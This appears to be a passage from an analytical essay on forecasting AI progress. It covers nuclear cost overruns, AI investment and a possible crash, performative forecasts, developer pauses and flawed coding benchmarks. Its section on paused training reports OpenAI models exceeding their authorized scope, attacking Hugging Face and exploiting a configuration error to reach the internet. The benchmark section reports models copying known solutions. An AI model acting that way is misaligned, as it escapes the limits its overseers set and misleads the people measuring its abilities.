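Nuclear construction in the United States is the standard example of a technology whose costs departed from their expected path under regulation. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, from the 1980s, compared 75 plants begun between 1966 and 1977. In 1982 dollars, plants begun in 1966–67 cost about \$700 per kilowatt of capacity, including financing, and those begun in 1974–75 cost about \$3,100.

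About three-quarters of the increase came from using more land, labor, materials and equipment. The study measured these by a plant's overnight cost, which is what it would cost if the builder could finish it instantly, with no interest or price rises along the way. Utilities, the electricity companies that ordered the plants, badly underestimated it:

| Construction began | First estimate (1982 dollars per kilowatt) | Estimate at 90% complete | Actual cost | Actual cost / first estimate |
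|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | \$298 | \$583 | \$623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | \$361 | \$877 | \$1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | \$404 | \$1,105 | \$1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | \$594 | \$1,773 | \$1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | \$615 | \$2,160 | \$2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | \$794 | \$1,937 | \$2,132 | 2.7 |

The last two groups include eight plants that were only about 90% complete, so the study used their latest cost estimates as actual costs. Utilities made higher initial estimates for each new group, but actual costs mostly rose faster. Construction took eight to eleven years on average, and regulators could change the requirements at any point. A plant begun under one set of rules often had to meet another, which meant redoing finished work.

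Analysts still dispute how much of the cost increase regulation caused. The Energy Information Administration had no direct measure of regulation, so it used the date when construction began as a proxy. With other factors held constant, overnight costs rose about 9% a year. But the industry gained experience over the same years, so the 9% combines the cost of new rules with any savings from learning. If experience lowered costs, the true effect of regulation was larger. This is Haavelmo's problem of quantities that move smoothly together. Management also affected costs, since utilities that managed their own construction built plants for about 35% less than those that hired outside managers.

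*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) uses a cost model to explain why the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, became more expensive between 1976 and 2017. Inspections and other safety procedures that interfered with construction explained about 30% of the increase. Another 30% came from research and design changes, some of which also served safety, and the remaining 40% or so came from falling productivity that no rule directly required. The first 30% covers only direct interference, in a building that accounted for 3–4% of a plant's cost, though people sometimes quote it as regulation's share of nuclear costs.

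For whole plants, the same researchers found that indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision made up 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. A 1988 government account attributed rising costs to new safety rules, but also to the companies' reactions to them, constant redesign, low morale and managers' preoccupation with inspections. Some of these costs came from how people responded to the rules, and nobody could have calculated them from the text of the rules.

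The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that regulation was the main cause and criticizes supporters of nuclear power who deny it. Comparisons between countries give this view some support. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* shows overnight costs reaching nearly \$11,000 per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars, for American reactors under construction at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, while French costs rose less. The technology alone therefore didn't determine the trend, but France differed from the United States in more than its safety rules.

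Researchers disagree about how to measure the cost of nuclear plants. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* collected overnight costs, which exclude interest, for 349 reactors. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected to that exclusion and argued that the study ignored problems with the French data. The exclusion matters for judging regulation because a rule that only delayed a plant would add interest without changing its overnight cost.

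A nuclear-style cost spiral is more plausible for data centers than for training runs. Data centers, like nuclear plants, are large local construction projects that need permits and a grid connection. A training run is usually over in months, which leaves less time for the rules to change before it finishes.

### Light rules, and no record of strict ones

The case for ignoring current AI laws in a forecast is fairly strong. The EU and California laws require testing, reporting and security for models above certain thresholds, but they don't cap how much compute developers may use. Even if compliance added 5% to the cost of compute, a trend of fourfold annual growth would fall less than two weeks behind. Data-center restrictions deserve more attention in a forecast of the next year or so, and they belong in the model as a change in the supply of compute.

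We can learn very little about strict regulation from the same evidence. In Lucas's terms, the data show how developers behave under one value of $\lambda$, a light-touch rule, and give no value of $\theta(\lambda)$ for a licensing system or a cap on training. Sims's reassurance that policies come and go doesn't help yet, because the EU's duties are little more than a year old and its power to fine is a few months old. A forecaster who extends a trend to 2030 needs the probability of a strict rule and an estimate of its effect, and AI's own history can't supply either. American utilities had a decade of rising costs to learn from, but their first estimates in 1976 were still too low by more than half.

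## Investment booms, crashes and expectations

A company that orders AI chips is guessing what customers will pay for computing power over the next several years, much as a utility that ordered a reactor was guessing its future costs. Lucas's argument fits this decision closely because his tax credit example was also about firms buying equipment based on their expectations.

Decisions like this account for most of the growth in compute. The compute used by the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) splits this growth into two factors: computation per dollar, which has grown about 1.5-fold a year as chips improved, and spending on chips, which has grown about 2.5-fold. Spending therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If budgets stayed level, the compute they buy would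 grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

### What a chip has to earn

Without a tax credit, the yearly return a machine must earn to meet Lucas's hurdle is $r+\delta$, the interest rate plus the share of its value it loses in a year. If next year's AI chips do 1.5 times as much per dollar, this year's lose a third of their value even if they still work perfectly. \$100 of chips must then earn about \$41 a year after running costs at an interest rate of 8%, and \$51 at 18%, which is 24% more. For a building that loses 3% of its value a year, the same rise in interest nearly doubles the hurdle, from \$11 to \$21 per \$100. A rise in interest rates is therefore likely to stop construction of new data centers before it makes chips a bad purchase.

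Expected demand can matter even more than interest. Suppose a company has just enough chips to meet this year's demand, and it buys enough to meet next year's. If it expects demand to grow to 2.5 times this year's level, it orders 1.5 new chips for every chip it has, but if it expects 1.5 times, it orders 0.5. The lower forecast cuts orders by two-thirds, even though the company still expects demand to grow by 50% and this year's revenue is the same.

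An analyst who fitted chip orders to revenue during the boom would have found a close relationship, but would now predict three times the actual number of orders. She could not detect the error from the revenue data alone. This is a very simple case of Lucas's $\theta(\lambda)$, with beliefs about future demand in place of a government's policy rule.

### The size of the bet

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent over \$400 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2025. After reporting first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about \$725 billion that year. As of their latest reports, they were on track to spend more than \$720 billion, roughly three times what they spent two years earlier, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026).

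Forecasts for 2027 are higher still, though they cover different groups of companies. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026) reports estimates from the rating agency Moody's, Al-Eqtisadiah's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026) reports those from the bank Goldman Sachs, and EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed \$1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports those from the research firm TrendForce.

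| Forecaster | Companies counted | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | The four, Oracle and CoreWeave | Over \$800 billion | Over \$1 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | Five largest US companies | Under \$800 billion (implied) | \$1.2 trillion |
| TrendForce | The four, Oracle and four Chinese companies | \$957 billion | Over \$1.5 trillion |

These forecasts already include a slowdown. The four companies' spending was due to grow by 77% in 2026, while Goldman and TrendForce expect growth of somewhat more than 50% in 2027, and Moody's minimum implies about 25%. Some of the extra money will pay for more expensive parts rather than more computing power. Meta gave higher component prices as a reason for raising its forecast earlier in the year.

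The companies used to pay for most of this out of their own earnings. In the year to June 2026, the six that Moody's follows generated \$644 billion in cash after dividends, much less than they were about to invest. Alphabet spent \$51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter and took in \$42.3 billion from its operations, as International Business Times' *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) reports. It raised another \$41 billion by selling bonds and shares.

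Five companies have also committed to more than \$3 trillion in future spending, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Of this, \$1.3 trillion is for leases that have not begun and \$1.9 trillion is for other purchases. Alphabet's commitments exceed \$1 trillion, about eight times the figure a year earlier. The total includes some spending unrelated to data centers, such as content licenses, and some of Meta's leases run for 30 years.

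Goldman estimates that the five companies will need about \$300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even. The hurdles above give a similar number. If half of \$1.2 trillion went to chips and half to buildings and power, the 2027 purchases alone would have to earn about \$310 billion a year after running costs.

Recent revenue figures for the two leading developers are uncertain because they come from unnamed sources. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near \$70 billion. Reuters, citing a single source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed \$65 billion by the end of July. The two figures add up to less than half of Goldman's break-even figure. The comparison is rough because the cloud companies have many other AI customers, and the developers pay much of their own revenue to the cloud companies to rent computing power.

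### From share prices to time horizons

A crash would begin with a fall in expectations, and expectations had fallen by December 2026. The Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on October 6. On October 29 Alphabet's shares fell 13.7%, their biggest drop on record, after it reported its results (NDTV Profit, *Alphabet Shares Extend Decline To 13.7%, Biggest Drop On Record*). A week later, after midterm voters backed limits on data centers, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*).

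Anthropic sold its shares to the public in mid-November at \$83 each. By November 25 they had traded below \$74, and the Nasdaq-100 was briefly 20% below its record. The index recovered most of that day's losses and closed 17% below the peak (The Business Times, *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide*, 2026). Warnings of a sharp correction can identify the danger without helping much to predict when it will happen. The Bank of England had warned in October 2025 that the risk was rising, but share prices climbed for most of another year.

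Falling expectations then raise the cost of borrowing. Lenders had begun to distinguish sharply between weaker and stronger companies. The yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reached almost 18%, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting \$74* (2026). The cost of insuring against default by Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX or CoreWeave reached record levels. Inflation of 3.8% also made a rise in official interest rates more likely, which would raise borrowing costs even for companies whose prospects had not changed. Moody's thinks higher financing costs could eventually restrain spending, especially at companies with less room to borrow.

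Cuts to orders come next. They usually come later than falls in share prices because a buyer with signed leases and purchase contracts can't stop at once. Evidence to the end of November suggests the cuts had hardly started. Microsoft had trimmed its forecast, but Alphabet kept its plan for 2026 and said spending would rise significantly in 2027.

Companies keep running chips they have already bought, even if buying them was a mistake. An H100 that draws 1.4 kilowatts, cooling included, costs roughly \$30,000 to buy and uses about \$1,000 of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. It has to earn thousands of dollars a year to justify its purchase, but little more than its electricity bill to justify leaving it on. If its owner goes bankrupt, the creditors have the same reason to keep it running.

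A collapse of investment therefore slows the growth of compute but does not reduce the amount installed. Suppose capital spending has been growing 1.75-fold a year, close to the recent pace of the four companies, and the compute a dollar buys keeps growing 1.5-fold a year. Installed compute then grows about 2.6-fold a year. The table shows the effect of changes in spending, assuming that no chips wear out and that developers' share of installed compute stays the same. The last column uses Whitfill and colleagues' rule that horizons grow in proportion to compute, and starts from a seven-month doubling time.

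| Capital spending | Growth of compute, first year | Growth of compute, second year | Horizon doubling time, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 1.75-fold a year | 2.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 7 months |
| Stops growing | 1.9-fold | 1.7-fold | 12 months |
| Halves, then stays level | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 17 months |

Capability would slow later than compute because it takes time to turn new chips into finished models, a delay that the equation from Whitfill and colleagues leaves out. If companies took three months to cut orders, deliveries under old contracts continued for another year, and training and release took nine more months, METR's line would start to bend two years after the market fell. A forecaster who saw the line continue through 2027 could easily conclude that the crash hadn't mattered.

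The table may also understate the damage, because it treats the crash only as a change in input. Firms may also change their behavior. A developer short of cash has a reason to shift chips from research to paying customers, and chip makers with fewer orders may spend less on designing the next generation. Both changes would reduce the capability that the remaining money buys. A shortage might also lead researchers to find cheaper methods, as in China, which would offset some of this loss.

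### The telecom bust

After the United States opened its telephone markets to more competition in 1996, companies borrowed heavily to build fiber-optic networks. Many of them believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a claim that the US Commerce Department repeated in 1998. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that traffic was doubling only about once a year. At the rate the companies believed, traffic would grow about 157-fold in two years, compared with fourfold at the rate Coffman and Odlyzko estimated.

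The industry's capital spending fell by roughly half, from about \$118 billion in 2000 to \$57 billion in 2003, according to the trade association USTelecom. The network operator Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with \$12.4 billion of debt, and two Asian companies then agreed to buy 61.5% of it for \$250 million. Only a few percent of the fiber was in use at the time. Some of that surplus was deliberate, because digging the trench cost far more than adding spare strands.

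By Odlyzko's estimates, traffic kept roughly doubling each year through 2002 despite the bust, because the new owners had bought their networks so cheaply that they could sell capacity at low prices. An analyst in 2000 could have forecast traffic well by extrapolating its true growth rate, but the same method would have failed badly for capital spending. The equivalent hope for AI is that the capability trend would continue even if a crash ruined the investors.

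AI differs from fiber in two ways that make the comparison less reassuring. Fiber lasts for decades, and new equipment at each end can make an old strand carry more, but chips that lose a third of their value every year are much less durable. Traffic also had room to grow in a nearly empty network, whereas AI developers are short of capacity now. According to Moody's, buyers have already reserved almost all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers will produce in 2027 and 2028.

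Still, a crash would probably free some capacity. If the rental price of compute halved, a developer with a fixed budget could afford twice as much, equivalent to six months of growth at fourfold a year. That gain would come only once, and developers would then need new chips to keep growing at the old rate. By then, fewer factories and data centers might be being built.

### Who could keep buying

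The largest buyers are much richer than the telecom companies were. Alphabet held \$265 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, enough to cover shortfalls at the third-quarter rate for more than seven years. If its capital spending doubled again while its operating cash flow stayed the same, the money would last little more than a year. Its reserves protect it well against a bad year in the markets, but much less against several more years of the trend people want to extrapolate.

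Customers have also committed to buying a lot of computing. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to \$30.7 billion a quarter, and its backlog of orders reached \$561 billion. Oracle reported \$664 billion in contracted future revenue. Such contracts are strong evidence of current demand, but future revenue from them depends on whether the customers can pay. Oracle builds data centers for OpenAI, which has to keep raising money from investors. If those investors lose confidence, Oracle's backlog and its access to credit could shrink at the same time.

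Governments might step in too. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points to state-backed computing clusters in China and the European Union. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in 2025. But American voters had just supported limits on data centers when the market fell, so it would be hard to win their support for rescuing the companies that build them. Public money would probably also go to different projects, such as domestic chip factories or defense, which might keep compute growing but help the models on METR's chart less.

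### A slowdown that needs no crash

Even if investors stay confident, spending can't outgrow the economy forever. The \$725 billion planned for 2026 is a little over 2% of US annual output of roughly \$32 trillion. If spending grew 1.75-fold a year and output stayed the same, spending would exceed 10% of output by 2029 and 100% by 2033. Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, say 5% a year, the compute it buys grows about 1.6-fold a year. AI could raise that limit by making the economy grow faster, but it would have to do so within a few years to sustain the present pace.

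In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Edelman and Ho (2025) expect a slowdown well before that ceiling. Investors don't know what larger models will earn, so they prefer to build, see how the products sell and then decide whether to build more. Bigger projects take longer, and Edelman and Ho's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between the decision to build and the finished product. If a developer increases its compute tenfold at each step, its compute grows 3.2-fold a year when a step takes two years, 2.2-fold when it takes three and 1.8-fold when it takes four. They estimate that a trillion-dollar cluster, which would have arrived around 2030 on the old trend, will arrive around 2035.

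Spending in 2026 does not show this slowdown. Companies committed huge sums before seeing returns on their previous investments, perhaps because they feared falling behind a rival more than overspending. However, Moody's does expect American data centers to take longer and cost more than planned. It says a grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European centers.

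In an earlier Epoch AI study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla and colleagues (2024) examined how far power, chip production, training data and delays inside the hardware would allow training runs to grow. They concluded that a run of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would be feasible by the end of the decade if developers were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers have since been willing to spend more than many people expected. Starting from Epoch AI's tentative estimate for GPT-5, training compute would have to grow about 4.4-fold a year to reach $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP by the end of 2030.

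A gradual slowdown and a crash call for different forecasts. A forecaster can predict the direction of a slowdown and include it by bending the spending trend downward. A crash is a sudden drop whose date nobody knows, and a recovery may follow. A forecast that averages the two into a single, slightly lower growth rate would not describe either one accurately.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

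Publishing a trend can help make it come true, an effect that Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, and pessimistic ones may slow it by discouraging investment. Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry built its technology roadmaps around the law, and companies expected to fall behind if they did not keep up with it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy."

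Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized the general problem in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcomes being predicted. Statisticians ordinarily look for the forecast that best fits the world as it is. Because a performative forecast changes that world, Perdomo and colleagues look for a fixed point, which is a forecast that is still the best one after people have reacted to it.

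Suppose an analyst predicts that spending on compute will grow by $f$ percent next year, and companies respond so that it actually grows by

$$g = 20 + 0.6f.$$

If everyone expected no growth, spending would grow by 20%. Each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.6 points to the outcome. The fixed point, where $f=g$, is $f = 20/(1-0.6) = 50$. Now suppose the analyst extrapolates in the simplest way, by predicting each year that last year's growth will continue. The table shows the results under this response and two others, all with the same fixed point of 50%.

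| Response to the forecast | First forecast | Actual growth in years 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| $g = 20 + 0.6f$ | 100% | 80%, 68%, 61%, 56% |
| $g = -10 + 1.2f$ | 60% | 62%, 64%, 67%, 71% |
| $g = -10 + 1.2f$ | 40% | 38%, 36%, 33%, 29% |
| $g = 75 - 0.5f$ | 100% | 25%, 63%, 44%, 53% |

When the forecast has only a weak effect on the outcome, the forecasts settle at 50%. When a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by more than a point, a slightly optimistic initial forecast leads to a boom and a slightly pessimistic one to a bust, even though the technology is the same. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated refitting converges if predictions have a weak enough effect on outcomes.

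The last row covers alarm, in which a forecast of fast growth leads people to restrain that growth. In a small instance in September 2026, the Nasdaq fell 147 points after AI executives called for a slowdown (CBS News, *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*, 2026). The November votes to limit data centers may have been a larger instance, though opponents also had local reasons, such as electricity prices and water use.

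A forecast at the fixed point is right every year, which makes its track record misleading. In the first example, the analyst who always predicts 50% is never wrong, yet spending would grow by only 20% if people stopped expecting growth. A compute trend that has held for a decade may also depend partly on people expecting it to continue.

Nobody has measured how strongly AI spending responds to published forecasts. The telecom boom suggests that forecasts can greatly increase investment without creating the demand they predict. The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days helped raise money for fiber, but it could not make people send twelve times as much data each year. A chart of time horizons can likewise persuade investors to pay for chips, but customers still have to find the resulting models worth the money. If they don't, the forecast will stop attracting the investment that has kept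 it accurate.

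## Developers' choices about training, release and benchmarks

Investors determine how much computing power AI developers can buy, but developers choose how to train a model, whether to release it and which test results to publish. Lucas's examples involved millions of households and firms, whose individual differences average out. The points on an AI capability chart come mostly from a handful of companies, so one company's decision can move the trend.

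Suppose a forecaster fits a line to five record-setting models released four months apart, each with twice the time horizon of the one before, and gets a doubling time of four months. If the company that released the fifth model had instead released one with half the horizon, the fitted doubling time would be five months. Over three years, a four-month doubling time implies 512-fold growth, and a five-month doubling time implies about 147-fold growth.

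### From pre-training to post-training

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and work through problems. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before answering, and extra post-training became much more valuable.

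In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a developer using the old methods might have spent \$200 million on pre-training and \$2 million on post-training. With the new methods, it could get the same performance by spending \$20 million on pre-training and the same \$2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to change course. Its very large GPT-4.5 had disappointed, and Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Applying the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long, so OpenAI applied them to a smaller one and released it as GPT-5. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. If GPT-5 had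 followed that pattern, it would have used about $10^{27}$ FLOP, some 15 times Epoch AI's tentative estimate of its actual training compute.

GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search, but a forecaster who assumed a fixed relationship between training compute and capability would have expected it to be worse. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, halving training compute with the same algorithms shortens the time horizon by about 27%.

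Other developers made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or 56-fold over the whole period. The largest models were often not the best, so a chart of the largest training runs would have stayed on trend even as a chart of the best models' training compute nearly flattened.

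Pre-training itself seems to have worked as well as before. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, with ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, did at least about as well as that relationship predicted. Developers had found a cheaper way to improve their models. In Haavelmo's terms, the link between compute and performance had more autonomy than the trend in training compute, which lasted only while bigger pre-training runs were the best use of money. The trend failed in the way Lucas described, although developers changed their choice because of a discovery rather than a new policy.

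The saving may be temporary. By one estimate cited by Epoch AI, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and any further increase would require a much larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to start growing again, with GPT-6 probably using more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but outsiders can't easily check the prediction without published compute figures. If the prediction was right, anyone who fitted a flatter trend in 2025 mistook a one-time reallocation for a lasting change.

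### Withheld models and paused training

Withholding a model can leave a gap in public data even if development continues at full speed. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. METR had access to an early version and added it to its chart in May, but a chart limited to publicly available models would have omitted it.

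OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI kept the model and whatever it had learned from building it. By late November it had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, as thezvi notes in *AI #196*. The resulting gap of a month or two in the public record doesn't show that OpenAI's research slowed.

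Training pauses slow development. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic announced the same month that it had paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings where models practice tasks) for several weeks.

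In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on October 1, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced this only on October 23. For three weeks, outsiders could easily have thought training was still paused.

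Anthropic then delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behavior matches human intentions). The table shows how much shorter the time horizon would be after each delay if horizons double every four months and all progress stops during the delay.

| Decision | Length | Shortfall in time horizon | Where it appears |
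|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training, September 2026 | 11 days | 6% | Development |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | 2 weeks | 8% | Development |
| Anthropic delays pre-training, from November 2026 | At least 6 weeks | At least 21% | Development |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June 2026 | 4 months | 50% | Public models only |

The figures for development are too high, because progress didn't stop completely. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that Anthropic's smaller experiments continued and would make up part of the lost time. Even a 21% shortfall would be hard to see on METR's chart, because its confidence intervals are so wide. The effect would also come late, and may not be visible until the second half of 2027 if the delay continues past January.

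Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the delay, because they never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts. But Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so it probably did postpone something. It also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so its public series continued while work on the next generation waited.

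Public models may fall further behind internal ones. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. A growing lag would flatten the public trend, as would government reviews that kept getting longer. If the lag grew by a month every four months, a true doubling time of four months would appear to be about 5.3 months in public data.

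### How one pause affects everyone else

A developer that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up and may lose customers, researchers and investors to them. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months.

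Suppose two developers each value a joint slowdown at 3 and an open race at 2. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer the joint slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, describes this pressure and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

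Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped the pledge in February 2026 in response to competition. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A forecaster who relied on the old pledge would have overestimated the chance of a pause, while one who inferred from its removal that Anthropic would never slow down alone would have been surprised by the delay in November.

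Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for slower growth in capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that developers accept outside evaluators on their premises, that democratic governments and the industry set the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip controls. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. These endorsements fit the game, in which everyone prefers a joint slowdown, but developers give up much less by endorsing a slowdown than by pausing.

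Eleven weeks later there was still no new law. Companies may also be unable to agree among themselves to slow down, because competition authorities could treat the agreement as a cartel. OpenAI asked lawmakers whether such an agreement would be legal. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to help build its successor, with an exception for safety work.

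A recurring wait differs from a single pause because it can change the slope of a trend. If the new model would make research $s$ times as fast as the old one does, a wait of $w$ days delays the next model by

$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right) \text{ days.}$$

The rule delays progress more when the new model speeds up research more. A 90-day wait causes a delay of 15 days if the model makes research 20% faster and 45 days if it doubles the speed. A 15-day delay in every four-month generation would lengthen a four-month doubling time to about four and a half months. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, which would cause a delay of about two days if research were 20% faster and a week if its speed doubled.

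It is hard to say how rivals respond to a pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Google had almost certainly planned them before it could have known about Anthropic's delay. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of Amodei's second essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may not show that investors reward caution. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier to set an example for other companies also encourages them to race.

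Lucas thought people's responses could be predictable under a clearly announced rule, but Anthropic has not announced one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but only Anthropic knows how much progress would be enough. Rivals planning their own training runs and anyone forecasting the trend therefore have to guess how long the delay will last.

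### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Developers also influence the tests that forecasters use to measure progress. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related point at about the same time. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more likely it is to be corrupted and to distort the activity it is meant to monitor. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores have a reason to drill pupils on the test. The scores then become less informative, and the teaching may get worse.

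The Lucas critique can apply without a target or a misleading number. In Lucas's tax credit example, firms buy different amounts of equipment because the rules have changed, not to influence the investment figures, which can be accurate. The critique overlaps with Goodhart's law when a government tries to exploit a relationship such as the Phillips curve, because its attempt at control is also the change of policy.

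A developer that shifts compute to post-training because post-training works better is behaving as Lucas would expect. If the developer trains its models on problems that resemble a popular benchmark because customers compare the scores, Goodhart's law applies. If its researchers neglect more useful work to raise those scores, Campbell's law applies as well.

OpenAI's recent suggestion to monitor the pace of AI progress using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could create the same problem. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that developers calculate perplexity differently. If governments set limits based on perplexity, developers would have a reason to improve their models through post-training instead, as they began to do in 2024. The recorded trend in perplexity could then slow while capability kept rising.

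### Two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which could have meant that progress in coding was slowing.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives another explanation. The company had engineers review 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, were therefore flawed. If no model could solve them, scores could not exceed about 84%, so the curve would have to flatten soon after 80.9% no matter how good the models became.

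Models must also have seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, which inflated their scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the information provided. All the models OpenAI examined, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Developers need not have trained on the problems deliberately, since they train on public code anyway. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

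OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it retracts the recommendation. By that estimate, a model that passed only the sound tasks could score no more than about 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks, some of which accept incomplete solutions.

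OpenAI has a stake in these findings because its own models compete on both benchmarks, but outsiders found similar problems. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' revision histories.

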